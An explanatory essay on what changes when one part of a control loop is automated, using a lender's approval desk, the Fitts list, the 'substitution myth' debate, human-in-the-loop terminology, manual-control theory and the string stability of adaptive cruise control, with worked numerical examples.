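# What changes when one part of a control loop is automated: the loop's structure and the people in it

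## What is a control loop, and what would it mean for its structure to change?

A control loop is a repeating cycle in which someone or something observes a situation, decides what to do about it, acts, and observes the result. The idea belongs to engineering and to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things that the mathematician Norbert Wiener launched in 1948. People now also apply it to companies, armies and public offices. Automation usually takes over only one element of the loop (the observing, the deciding or the acting), and people keep the others. Whether the others then carry on as before depends on what "the structure of the loop" means, and it can mean more than one thing.

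A thermostat is the usual example of a control loop. Someone sets it to 20 degrees. It measures the room at 18, switches the heating on, and measures again. It switches the heating off when the room reaches 20 and back on when the room cools. Each measurement depends partly on what the thermostat did after the previous one. A heater on a timer that runs from six to eight every morning also warms the room, but the room's temperature doesn't affect what the heater does. Engineers call the thermostat's arrangement a closed loop and the timer's an open loop.

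Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, divide the loop into three functions: sensing, decision-making and intervention. They work backwards from the goal. To reach it, a system must be able to act on its surroundings, something must select the action, and whatever selects it needs information about those surroundings. In their account, sensing includes measuring what the last intervention changed, which closes the loop. They don't restrict what performs each function, so the sensor can be a thermometer or a clerk, and the decision-maker can be a committee. A decision to do nothing still counts as a turn of the loop.

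The control loop appeals to people who study automation largely because it describes the work without specifying who does it. Schrills and Franke (2026), in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, describe a technician who keeps an industrial oven at the right temperature by reading a thermometer, comparing the reading with a target and turning dials. An automatic controller does the same with a sensor, a stored target and a heater, so one diagram can represent both. But two things can fit the same box in a diagram and still behave quite differently, so the shared diagram doesn't establish that the controller can simply take the technician's place. Schrills and Franke offer it as a framework for designers and say that its ability to predict behaviour is still untested.

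### The approval desk

A lender's approval desk follows the same pattern but involves more people. An application lists the applicant's income, debts, employment and credit history. A loan officer judges how likely the applicant is to repay, and the lender makes or refuses the loan. If the lender makes it, the borrower keeps up the repayments or misses some over the following months, and that affects how the officer judges similar applicants later.

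*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine can perform each stage to a greater or lesser degree. For the loan officer, the stages are collecting the form and the credit file, estimating the risk, deciding to approve or refuse, and paying out the money or sending the letter. Separating analysis from choice is useful because a computed risk score automates the analysis but, on paper, leaves the choice to the officer, whereas Chin and colleagues' "decision-making" covers both. However, *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) notes that in fully automated systems the choice usually comes down to a threshold, such as approving an application if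 the prediction clears a certain number. Once somebody has set the threshold, the analysis in effect determines the choice.

The desk sees only some of its own results. An applicant whom the lender refuses never gets the chance to repay, so the lender doesn't find out whether the refusal was right. The share of unknown outcomes can be very large. *Hidden Tails* (2026), a paper on estimating the risk of rare, heavy losses from incomplete records, uses the American online lender LendingClub's public files for 2012. They contain 53,367 loans with a known outcome, 8,644 of which defaulted, and 337,277 rejected applications, so the outcome is unknown in 86% of cases.

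A lender can find out how the applicants it rejects would have repaid if it is willing to approve some of them and bear the losses. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain and approved 1,967 applications at random, including ones it would normally have turned down. Of the 39,579 applicants Monedo accepted in the ordinary way, 39% fell at least three months behind, compared with 66% of the random group. Some of that gap is what a lender wants, since screening is meant to select applicants who are better risks than average. The harm comes when the lender evaluates its screening using only the applicants it accepted.

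Kozodoi and colleagues measure the harm of training a lending model only on accepted applicants, using a simulation they call the acceptance loop. A model scores a batch of invented applicants, and the lender accepts those below a risk threshold. The lender then sees who repays, retrains the model on everyone accepted so far, and receives a new batch. This cycle repeats 500 times. When the model was tested on past accepted applicants, its rate of bad loans appeared to be about 1.4%. On a representative sample of all applicants, the rate was about 21%. The model improved as it gained data, but its rate of bad loans remained on average six percentage points higher than that of a model that also had access to the repayments of refused applicants.

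Statistics can't easily supply what is missing either. One standard correction needs a characteristic that predicts repayment but did not separately influence the lender's decision. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, looked for one in two sets of credit data and found none that was suitable. He argues that this was bound to happen because a lender that scores applicants well will already have used whatever predicts repayment.

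### Three senses of structure

Suppose the lender now replaces the officer's estimate of risk with a computed score. Whether this changes the loop's structure depends on which of three things "structure" means. The *connections* are the pattern of which element feeds which. The loop's *behaviour over time* is how fast it corrects an error and whether it settles, drifts or swings. The *roles* are who performs each function and who answers for it. People who argue about automation often have different ones in mind, and one can change without the others changing.

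People's roles can change even when the connections in the loop stay the same. When a credit score takes over the estimate of risk from a loan officer, it uses the same file, the estimate goes to the same approval step, and the same repayments come back. But the officer, who used to weigh each case, now acts on a number, and whoever sets the cut-off has gained much of the officer's old discretion. Poon (2009), in *From New Deal institutions to capital markets*, a history of credit scores in American mortgage lending, finds this shift in the first scorecards designed by the firm Fair, Isaac. Credit managers could use them to adjust the level of risk at which the staff on the floor screened applicants.

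Behaviour over time could change with the same diagram in place, and the roles need not move either. Say the officers already worked from a rough points table, and the lender swaps in a better score that they use in the same way. Under the old table two officers would often disagree about a borderline applicant, and some doubtful people got loans. Their repayments taught the lender something about doubtful people. If the new score sorts the borderline cases the same way every time, that trickle of information dries up, and later judgements rest on a narrower slice of the public. It could also go the other way, because a lender can retrain a score every month, while an officer may need years to notice that a certain kind of borrower has become unreliable. Neither effect would show on a chart of the desk. (How delay and strength of response decide whether a loop settles is a matter for the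 mathematics of feedback.)

The loop's connections can change even if everyone keeps their job. Suppose the lender buys a ready-made risk score, which an outside firm built on other lenders' customers and which nobody updates with this lender's repayments. The officer still signs the loans and answers for them, but repayments no longer inform the judgement of risk unless the officer remembers who defaulted and overrules the score.

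In Poon's history of mortgage lending, all of these changes happened together. In 1995 Freddie Mac, a federally chartered company that buys mortgages from lenders, added the FICO score, Fair, Isaac's commercial rating of consumers, to its new automated system for assessing loans. The company wanted only to screen borrowers more consistently. Until then, the people who judged single loans and the people who rated large bundles of loans for investors had used separate measures. The rating agency Standard & Poor's adopted the same score, so a number introduced to help approve loans was now also used in pricing securities. In 1998, half of prime mortgages and under a third of riskier ones had a credit score in their data files; by 2003, virtually all mortgages did. Lenders, who had previously chosen between approving and rejecting a borrower, could now offer each grade of borrower a loan at a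 different price. Poon traces the growth of subprime lending to that possibility.

The new connections appeared because rating agencies and lenders outside the federally backed market built on the score. Poon is clear that a lender can use a graded scale conservatively, only to screen people out, and that Freddie Mac meant to do so. That is a reason to doubt that the score created the connections by itself. One industry's history is limited evidence about automation in general, particularly when so much capital was arriving at the same time. But it does make it hard to assume that only the parts of a loop directly connected to an automated estimate will ever use it.

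### In, on and out of the loop

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, complain that "human in the loop" covers both the person who labels examples for a learning system and the manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation. Under their proposed causal test, a person is in the loop if the process cannot produce its result without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the process produces its result by default but the person can prevent, change or override it.

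An officer at the approval desk who must sign before any money moves is in the loop, even if the officer signs everything unread. If loans go out at five o'clock unless the officer stops them, the officer is on the loop. The two arrangements may look much alike from the outside, and they are adjacent levels on Parasuraman and colleagues' scale of automation. At the first level, the computer acts if the human approves; at the next, it gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux argue that this step gives the person a different kind of causal role, although on the scale it is just one more increment of machine authority.

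They don't separately define the person out of the loop, who has no part in the running process. Their nearest case is a car that brakes in an emergency, too fast for the driver to correct it. Even then, someone who can adjust the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand, and revise it with experience, still has a corrective influence, which they call anticipatory. By that reasoning, when a lender approves loans instantly by computer, the officer who used to judge them is out of the loop, while the manager who reviews the cut-off every quarter is on the loop.

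The answer also depends on which process one is asking about. A loan officer who receives a computed score and then decides has no part in producing the score, but the loan can't be made without the officer. Baum and Laux's example is a judge who consults a computed risk of reoffending before ruling on parole. Readers therefore learn little from the phrase "human in the loop" until someone names the process. Even then, the phrase doesn't indicate whether the person exercises any judgement, so the oversight duties that lawmakers attach to such positions require more than a person's presence.

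### Is a decision system a loop at all?

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* against using the phrase "in the loop" for most decision systems. In a robot, information flows from the sensors to a controller, and instructions flow back to the motors, which completes the loop. A system that helps to decide on loans or benefits draws its information from many places, and nobody routinely expects the decision to return to them. The return path, they write, "is precisely what is absent". They suspect that the phrase sounds reassuring because people also use it for being kept informed, as when a colleague copies you into a message. They accept one real case, interactive machine learning, in which people's corrections feed back into a model while it learns, but they regard it as far from ready for serious decisions. Deployed systems, they say, apply models whose training is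 already finished.

For a single application this is right. The applicant applies, the lender answers, and that is the end of it. The objection weakens once one looks at the desk over a few years, because a finished model may be finished only until the next update. Chin and colleagues allow for a company that gathers data for years before one decision; a slow loop is still a loop. And Pagan and colleagues, who went through 24 papers on automated decisions, sort out five routes by which a decision can come back to affect the system that made it:

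- It can change who applies next, if people from a group that often meets refusal stop trying.
- It can change the people themselves, as when a news feed shifts its readers' opinions.
- It can change what the records say about them: a borrower who repays gets a better credit score, and one who defaults gets a worse one.
- It can change the outcome, since a high interest rate makes default more likely.
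- It can change the data from which the model learns, because only accepted applicants produce a repayment history.

Pagan and colleagues count the last route as a feedback loop through the model only if the lender's decisions affect the data it receives. If the same data would arrive whatever the lender decided, they consider it an open system with a memory. The lender's lack of data about the applicants it refuses is a problem for the lender, but it also makes retraining the model a loop in their sense, because the data depend on whom the lender accepts.

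Feedback is a broader idea than control, however, so Wilson and colleagues' scepticism is still partly justified. A high interest rate that pushes a borrower into default has fed back into the outcome, but nobody is using that feedback for control unless the lender notices the defaults and reconsiders its rates. A control loop needs a goal, an action that bears on it, and an observation of the result that can change the next action. The thermostat and the oven qualify, as does a lender that compares repayments with its predictions and adjusts the score or the cut-off, however rarely. An office that ranks applicants for a single round of grants and never learns how the money was used does not qualify. Neither does the desk with the bought-in score, if no one there looks at the repayments any more.

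## Can one element be replaced while the rest stays as it was?

The substitution claim is that a machine can take over one element of a loop without changing the other elements or their connections. People rarely defend it in those words, but they often plan by it. A lender that weighs the price of a new credit score against the hours its officers spend estimating risk is assuming that the rest of the approval desk will cost and work the same as before. *Disentangling Innovation Practices in Automation-Adopting Organizations* (2026), drawing on earlier studies, counts the idea of machines as simple substitutes for human abilities among the misconceptions that are common even where automation is most advanced. Whether it is a misconception depends on the strength of the arguments for it, the best of which come from human-factors research (the study of how people work with machines), systems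 theory and economics.

### Giving each function to whoever does it better

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air traffic control, including how to divide the work between human controllers and machines. It contained eleven statements now called the Fitts list. Six described things that people appeared to do better than the machines of the day: detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing much information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively (from cases to a general rule), and exercising judgement. The other five described things that machines appeared to do better: responding quickly and applying great force smoothly, doing routine tasks, holding information briefly and then erasing it, deducing and calculating, and doing many things at once.

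Read literally, the list is a method of function allocation, which means deciding which of a system's functions go to people and which to machines. A designer takes the functions one at a time and assigns each to whoever performs it better. At the approval desk, a computer would calculate risk, and the officer would still judge unusual applications that fit no category. This method gives the right answer only if the comparison for one function doesn't depend on who performs the others. Officers may judge unusual applications well because they estimate the risk of ordinary ones all day, and in that case comparing the two functions separately will give the wrong answer.

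Critics have objected to the Fitts list for most of its history. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, try to explain why it has persisted despite the criticism. They treat it as a scientific theory meant to explain which functions people hand to machines, and they assess it against six criteria that cognitive scientists use for their own models.

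De Winter and Dodou argue that the list is plausible because people do automate mainly for the sake of precision, power, speed or cost. They consider its explanations adequate because the eleven statements are consistent with each other and rest on what psychologists knew about overload, fatigue and short-term memory. The list is short enough to meet the criteria of interpretability and simplicity easily, especially since some rival methods need elaborate calculations for small decisions. One runs a queueing model of the driver's mind to work out how long a car should wait between messages. The list is also descriptively adequate, since in actual systems computers mostly gather data and run the routine control, while operators diagnose, plan and decide. De Winter and Dodou have the most difficulty defending its generalisability. They concede that by 2011 computers could play chess, recognise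 faces and, through machine learning, reason inductively, so part of the human column was already out of date, and more of it is now.

A pass on all six would show that the list correctly predicts what people automate, but it wouldn't prove the substitution claim, which concerns what then happens to the work they keep. De Winter and Dodou acknowledge that the list leaves out the interconnections between functions, along with motivation, learning and the organisation around the work, but they think it is acceptable for a simple theory to leave things out. They also point out that the 1951 report was much more cautious than the list people remember from it. Fitts and his co-authors urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over when these broke down. They expected pilots who relied too much on the autopilot to lose some of their skill in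 manual control. In 1962 Fitts himself called the attempt to make a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

Some direct evidence suggests that dividing work by strengths can leave the human share intact, at least in a simple physical task. In *Fitts' List Revisited* (2025), a person and a robot shared a task that required control of both position and force. Participants preferred the division based on Fitts' list, in which they guided the position and the robot supplied the force, to the reverse. They found this arrangement more useful and satisfying than working unassisted, and they still felt in control of the positioning. But unlike a loan officer using a credit score, they were in physical contact with the work the whole time and could feel what the robot was doing.

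### Parts that hardly affect each other

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) gives a more general reason to think that parts of a system can change separately. Simon describes two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Tempus's unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into the watch, so when he is interrupted, only the subassembly he is working on falls apart.

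Suppose the chance of an interruption is 1 in 100 for each part added. Tempus finishes a watch without interruption with probability 0.99^1000, or about 44 times in a million attempts. Hora completes a subassembly with probability 0.99^10, or about nine times in ten. Hora must complete 111 assemblies for each watch, but he loses only about 5 parts' work to each interruption, compared with 100 for Tempus. From these figures, Simon calculates that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch.

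Simon used the story to explain why complex things in nature and society so often consist of parts within parts. Applying his work to automation is an inference from his account of how such systems behave once they exist. He calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions among its subsystems are weak, though not negligible, compared with the interactions inside them. In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends on them, but only on their overall state. If a control loop were like this, a designer could replace one element and expect the others to behave as before, at least for a while.

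His example is a building with perfect outside insulation, thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within a room even out after a few hours, though the rooms still differ, and the whole building reaches one temperature after a few days. If two equal spaces exchange heat at a rate *r*, the gap between their temperatures shrinks in proportion to e^(−2*rt*), where *t* is the time elapsed. If *r* is 1 per hour for two cubicles, the gap halves in 21 minutes. If *r* is 0.01 per hour for two rooms, it takes about 35 hours. Someone who turned up the heating in one room and checked next door an hour later would conclude that the rooms were independent. A one-month trial of a new credit score has the same weakness, because most borrowers who will default take longer than a month to do so.

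Simon observes that the boundaries between departments work much like the walls between rooms, because people deal mostly with a few colleagues nearby. So a lender can probably automate its approval desk without much immediate effect on its payroll office. But the elements within one loop are more like cubicles within a room, because observing, deciding and acting are there to affect each other. With a fixed cut-off, for example, a credit score settles the loan officer's decision even though it reaches the officer as a single number.

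Simon considers the economy nearly decomposable except for household consumption, which has strong links to most industries. A person who performs several tasks in a workplace links them in a similar way, because a change in one task can affect the attention available for the others.

### Adding up the tasks

Economists often model production as a set of tasks, each of which either people or machines can do. In the simplest version, the gain from automation is a multiplication:

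gain in productivity = share of tasks automated × average cost saved on each

Suppose estimating risk accounts for 20% of the cost of handling a loan application, and a computed score does it at half the cost. Handling an application then costs 10% less (0.20 × 0.50). This calculation uses no information about the other 80%.

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025, first circulated in 2024), Acemoglu applies this reasoning to a whole economy. He uses a version of Hulten's theorem, under which an improvement in one part of an economy raises total output in proportion to that part's share. He put the share of tasks affected within ten years at about 4.6% and the average saving on them at a little over 14%. Their product is a gain of about 0.66% over the decade in total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital. His inputs came from studies of AI tools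 from 2023 and earlier, so the estimate now mainly serves to illustrate the method. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same two factors but estimates them from newer studies and a wider range of occupations.

Hulten's theorem doesn't require tasks to be independent, because for a small saving, a task's share of costs already reflects how much the rest of production uses it. Multiplying that share by the saving becomes unreliable when the saving is large enough to change the shares, or when automating one task changes how well people do another. Economists' models of interdependent tasks address the second case.

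New work changes the calculation in a simpler way. If the officer now has to check the scores, and the checking costs 4% of what an application used to cost, the saving falls from 10% to 6%. If *s* is the automated share, *c* the saving on that share and *m* the cost of the added work, the gain is *s* × *c* − *m*. A manager who measures *m* can still treat the change as a substitution, though a less profitable one. Critics of the substitution view think this misses most of what has happened.

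### The substitution myth

In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) argue that no division of tasks by "who does what" can work, because the real effects of automation are qualitative. ("MABA-MABA", for "men are better at, machines are better at", is a nickname for the Fitts list.) They write that automation "transforms human practice and forces people to adapt their skills and routines". Critics who share this view use the term "substitution myth", introduced by Sarter, Woods and Billings in 1997, for the belief that a machine can take over a person's task and leave the rest unchanged. Dekker and Woods also argue that people and computers don't have fixed strengths and weaknesses that a designer could match up. An officer who starts working with a score may get better at spotting what it leaves out and worse at noticing a debt that doesn't fit the stated income. A comparison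 of officer and machine made beforehand would not have shown either change. Dekker and Woods want designers to ask how to make people and automation work well together.

In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues explain that automating a subtask creates new work because it divides the task between two parties, who then depend on each other in ways that didn't exist before. When one officer both estimated the risk and made the decision, the officer already knew the estimate and any doubts about it. With a computed score, the officer has to find out what the score covers and when to distrust it, and whoever maintains the score has to find out how officers use it. Bradshaw and colleagues add that people can't coordinate with a machine whose state and next action they can't observe or predict. The officer is also left with whatever the designers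 could not automate, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983.

*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) describes an example of this extra work from a 1996 study by Cook and Woods of new equipment for monitoring patients on heart-lung bypass. Before each operation, technicians plugged in the cables, labelled the channels, zeroed the pressure sensors, assigned the channels to a window with a fixed scale and called that window up on the screen. Without this setup, the anaesthetic team could not follow rapid changes in the patient's blood pressure. The staff had worked out the procedure themselves and came to call the result the "normal" screen, although somebody had to set it up again every time. *Disentangling Innovation Practices* cites the term "patchwork" for such work, which fills the gap between what an AI system is supposed to do and what it accomplishes.

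*Detecting Occurrences of the "Substitution Myth"* turns the argument into a rule for the diagrams in engineers' formal models. At present, engineers can replace a person with a machine in a diagram and leave the rest unchanged. The paper argues that somebody must then make sure the machine is working properly, and it offers a template that includes this supervision. Its military examples are the self-protection of forces in electronic warfare and the command of sensors and weapons on land. In this version of the thesis, automating an element of a control loop changes the connections as well as the roles, because the element gains one link that carries information about its performance to a supervisor and another that carries corrections back.

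But the rule is easy to overstate, because the person the machine replaced needed supervision too. A lender audits its officers, and checking one score may take less effort than checking forty people. Supervision is also a function, so the lender could hand it to another machine. By the rule, that machine would need its own supervisor. In practice the series ends where somebody decides that more checking isn't worth the effort. A designer who adds a supervising function should therefore compare it with the supervision that was there before, rather than assume it is all extra.

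### Could evidence refute the myth thesis?

In defense of the Fitts list, De Winter and Dodou say that theories of human-machine cooperation help identify what a designer should consider, but give no explicit answer on whether to automate a given function. It is also hard to compare how well such theories fit the data, or to say what would prove them false. De Winter and Dodou reject the accusation that the list treats machines as simple replacements for people, because human abilities that machines lacked are one of its main themes.

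Their point about testing is fair against the broadest form of the myth thesis. If any change in anyone's routine counts as evidence against substitution, every machine confirms the thesis and nothing could refute it. Bradshaw and colleagues quote with approval a US Defense Science Board report's claim that people supervise all machines "to some degree". That is true if noticing that the living room is cold counts as supervising the thermostat, but a definition of supervision that broad doesn't help a designer.

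The thesis can be tested once someone specifies how much new work to expect. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper on software that carries out governance reviews, proposes a suitable measure. If a deployed system does accepted work that people used to do, and the same output and quality now take fewer hours of human labour, then the system has substituted for part of their work, even if the remaining staff are called supervisors. The paper's experiment used an artificial, carefully prepared environment in which the software could perform the specified operations. It didn't measure how many hours the software would save in a real office, where facts and policies are messier and people have to build and maintain the interfaces. A study in a real office could measure that, and the result could be evidence against the critics.

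Dekker and Woods could answer that hours are the wrong measure, because an officer who spends three hours watching scores has a different job from one who spent six hours judging applicants. I think most people whose jobs have changed in this way would agree. The lender has still saved three hours, though. The two sides partly mean different things by "structure", and the officer's role can change a good deal even when the hours and the output turn out as the lender planned.

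The Fitts list is also hard to refute. De Winter and Dodou reduce it to the rule that people should automate a function if the machine surpasses the human at it, and not otherwise. Unless someone independently measures whether the machine surpasses the human, a defender of the list can explain why any function was left to people by saying that machines were not yet good enough at it.

*Function allocation in complex systems* (2013) takes a position between the two camps. It keeps the question of who does what but treats it as part of designing the whole work system, and it calls for the people who commission, implement and use the system to help answer it. This seems right as far as it goes, because engineers do have to decide what to automate, and they can do so without assuming that each function is independent of the others. But they still need a way to tell which replacements are likely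 to disrupt the rest of the system.

### When a swap is clean

Hollnagel and Dekker write that substitution works only when the parts don't interact and don't wear appreciably. For a control loop this is too strict, since its elements always interact. A brake pad interacts with the disc, and mechanics replace brake pads every day. It is enough that the new part affects its neighbours in the same way as the old one, in every respect on which they depend. For an element of a control loop, that comes to four conditions:

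- *The interface is stable.* The machine works from the same information and returns a result that means the same to whoever receives it. A score of 640 doesn't tell a manager what an officer's note would, if the note says that the applicant has a steady job but missed two payments after an illness.
- *The speed and the pattern of errors stay the same.* Equal accuracy on average is not enough. If two officers check a file independently and each misses 10% of bad applicants, 1% get past both. If both officers simply follow the same score, and the score misses 10%, then 10% get past.
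- *Failures show themselves.* When an officer is ill, the desk is empty. A score that no longer fits the people applying still produces a number for each of them.
- *The tasks share no attention or learning.* Doing the automated task did not keep anyone alert, informed or in practice for the tasks that people keep.

A thermostat that replaces a householder's hand on the heating switch meets these conditions well enough. It responds to the same room temperature and works the same switch. It reacts sooner than the householder would, but a room warms so slowly that this makes little difference, and an error of a degree or so does no harm. If it breaks, people feel cold. Working the switch by hand taught the householder nothing needed for any other task. Even Bradshaw and colleagues allow that a thermostat manages its limited task very well on its own until it loses its calibration, and they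 accept that minimising human involvement can make sense in some factory jobs. But they note that a household thermostat would not do for the outdoors in Antarctica. A swap that is clean for a machine in one setting can stop being clean when the setting changes.

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner is a case in which the conditions failed, although the manufacturer was trying to keep the pilot's side of the loop unchanged. As Hollnagel and Dekker describe it, Boeing insisted that pilots who already flew earlier 737s needed no new training, and it added software to smooth out the differences between the models. Neither pilots nor airlines knew that the software existed. When it took over and pushed the nose down, the pilots had little chance of understanding what was happening, and two aircraft crashed. The interface was stable only as long as the software worked properly. When it didn't, the crew saw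 an aircraft diving for no reason they had learned to recognise. (Simulator studies have measured how often people catch a machine's mistakes in less extreme conditions.)

Shared attention and learning are the hardest of these things to check in advance, because organisations seldom write them down. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) describes workplaces in which an AI system took over the coordination of work from managers. "I miss the connections I had with managers or even other workers," one participant said. Workers had also raised concerns and learned the workplace's norms while talking to managers about the day's assignments, and they had fewer chances to do either once the system took over. These are workers' accounts, and they don't establish how much the output suffered. But a designer listing the manager's functions would probably have written only "assign tasks". Hollnagel and Dekker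 call this the difference between work as imagined and work as done, and they advise asking the people who do the work why they do it the way they do.

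## If the diagram stays the same, does the loop still behave the same?

The loop may behave differently when a machine takes a person's place in the diagram, even if the machine is just as accurate, if it responds later or more strongly than the person did. Control theory, the mathematics of feedback, can predict the difference. Road traffic is a good place to check these predictions because researchers can record the speed of every car before and after a machine takes over part of the driving.

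### Gain, delay and stability

A person in a shower feels that the water is cold and turns the tap. If the pipe is long, the water stays cold for several seconds, so the person turns the tap further, and then the water comes out scalding. The *gain* of this loop is how far the person turns the tap for a given error in temperature. The *delay* is the time between turning the tap and feeling the effect. The loop is *stable* if the temperature settles at its target after a disturbance, and unstable if the swings keep growing. High gain does no harm when the delay is short, and a long delay does no harm when the gain is low, but together they can make the loop unstable.

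### How people adapt to what they control

In the 1960s engineers worked out how trained people behave in one simple control task, which is to keep an unpredictable error on a display as close to zero as possible. Mulder, Pool and colleagues (2017), in *Manual control cybernetics*, review this research and give its best-known result, the crossover model:

H_p(jω)H_c(jω) = (ω_c/jω)e^(−jωτ)

H_p describes how the person responds to an error that swings back and forth at frequency ω, and H_c describes how the aircraft or other machine responds to the person. Their product describes the two together. The term ω_c/jω means that together they correct slow errors strongly and fast ones weakly. (j is the square root of −1, which engineers use to keep track of timing.) At the crossover frequency, ω_c, the correction is as large as the error, so a higher ω_c means a higher gain. The term e^(−jωτ) is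 a delay of τ seconds, which includes the time the person needs to see the error and move.

The loop as a whole behaves much the same whatever the machine is, because the person supplies what the machine lacks. If moving the stick sets the machine's speed, the person only needs to respond in proportion to the error. If it sets the machine's position, the person has to build up the correction gradually. If it sets the machine's acceleration, the person also has to react to how fast the error is changing, so they can act ahead of it.

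When engineers replace the machine, the loop performs as before only because the pilot behaves quite differently. An engineer who measured only the loop's performance would miss this change and could take the result as support for the substitution claim.

Mulder and colleagues acknowledge that the crossover model holds only for well-trained people who see just the error and can't predict it, which they consider the exception in manual control. Drivers see the road ahead and can act before an error appears, and no equally general model covers that. The crossover model also describes only people who have finished adapting. It doesn't predict how long a pilot will take to get used to new controls, or how the loop will behave in the meantime.

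### What a short delay can do

Suppose a loop has ω_c = 4 radians per second and a delay of 0.25 seconds. An error that swings at this frequency completes a cycle every 1.57 seconds. If the correction lags by half a cycle, the error has already reversed when the correction arrives, so the correction makes it worse. Engineers express lag as an angle, with 360° to a cycle, so the limit of half a cycle is 180°. The 1/jω term adds 90° of lag, and the delay adds 0.25/1.57 of a cycle, or 57°. That leaves 33°, the *phase margin*, which is how much more lag the loop can take before its swings begin to grow.

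Suppose someone adds a component that delays the signal by 0.15 seconds, such as a display that smooths out jitter. The diagram barely changes, and the display may well be easier to read. But the loop's delay now causes 92° of phase lag, and the loop is unstable unless the person responds less strongly.

| Loop | ω_c (rad/s) | Delay (s) | Lag from the delay | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 0.25 | 57° | 33° |
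| With the new component | 4 | 0.40 | 92° | −2° |
| With the new component and a gentler response | 2.5 | 0.40 | 57° | 33° |

The equation also means that the error shrinks at a rate of ω_c times its size τ seconds earlier. In the original loop, a sudden error of 10 units overshoots to 5 on the other side, swings back to about 2 and dies away. With the new component, it overshoots to 11, swings back to slightly more than 11 and keeps growing. When the person lowers ω_c to 2.5, the loop is stable again and the error follows its original pattern, but takes 1.6 times as long.

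A controller with fixed settings can't do this. Suppose that new steering gear responds twice as strongly to the stick. By the crossover model, a trained person would make movements half as large, and ω_c would stay at 4. A fixed controller would make the same movements as before, and ω_c would double to 8. The delay of 0.25 seconds would then add 115° of phase lag, and the loop would be unstable. So when a machine replaces the person, the loop may also lose the adaptation that had made other replacements appear to have no effect. Mulder and colleagues remark that this ability to adapt is often the only reason people are still in the loop.

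The same arithmetic applies to slower loops. Suppose a lender adjusts its approval cut-off every month but takes a year to find out whether each cut-off was right. In this simple model, if the lender corrects more than about an eighth of the apparent error each month, its lending will swing between too strict and too lax, and the swings will grow. Replacing an officer's slow revisions with monthly retraining could therefore make lending less stable, even if every update were sensible given the data available.

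### Stable cars in an unstable line

Adaptive cruise control, or ACC, controls following distance for the driver. The driver chooses a maximum speed and a gap, and still steers. A sensor, usually radar, measures the distance to the car in front, and the system accelerates or brakes to keep the gap. The connections are the same as when the driver judged the distance by eye, because each car still responds to the one ahead.

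Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, distinguish the stability of a single car from that of a line of cars. A car is *locally stable* if it settles back to the right speed and distance after a disturbance, as long as the car in front drives steadily. A line is *string stable* if disturbances don't grow as they pass from car to car.

A line of locally stable cars can fail to be string stable. Suppose the leader slows by 5 mph. The car behind reacts a moment later, when the gap has already shrunk. To open the gap again, it may have to drive more slowly than the leader for a while, so it slows by 5.2 mph before settling at the leader's new speed. The third car is now following a car that slowed by 5.2 mph, so it slows by slightly more than that. Most systems hold a constant time gap, which means a slower car needs less distance. If the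 time gap is long enough, this makes up for the late reaction, and no car has to slow by more than the one in front.

In the simplest model of such a car, each gap has a matching speed, which is the gap divided by the chosen time gap *T*. The car moves towards that speed with a relaxation time τ, the time it takes to close about 63% of the difference. (This τ is a gradual response, not the pure delay of the crossover model.) In symbols:

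τ × acceleration = gap/*T* − speed

If the leader's speed swings at frequency ω, the follower's speed swings too. Solving the equation gives the size of the follower's swing relative to the leader's:

ratio = 1/√[(1 − *T*τω²)² + *T*²ω²]

The line is string stable if this ratio never exceeds 1. Multiplying out the brackets, this means *T*² − 2*T*τ + *T*²τ²ω² can never be negative. For very slow swings the last term is almost zero, so the time gap *T* must be at least twice the relaxation time τ.

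At a time gap of 1.5 seconds, a car with τ = 0.6 seconds passes because 2τ is 1.2 seconds, while a car with τ = 1.0 second fails because 2τ is 2.0 seconds. Both are locally stable, so a test behind a steadily driven car would find nothing wrong with either. The failing car most amplifies swings that repeat about every 15 seconds, and it amplifies those by only 3.3%. But 20 such cars in a row would turn a 2 mph swing into a 3.8 mph swing, while 20 cars with τ = 0.6 seconds would reduce it to 0.8 mph.

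A carmaker could remove the instability by lengthening the gap to 2 seconds, but then fewer cars would fit on the road. It could also make the car respond faster, which passengers may find less comfortable.

### Seven models and a line of eight cars

*Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2019) tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers. The researchers recorded more than 1,200 miles of driving, in which a lead car followed set speed patterns and the test car followed it with adaptive cruise control on. In some tests the lead car alternated between 55 and 49 mph, and in others it slowed briefly and then returned to speed. The manufacturers don't publish their control software, so the researchers fitted a model of each car to the recordings and checked whether it was string stable. None of the seven cars passed,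 at either the shortest or the longest following distance.

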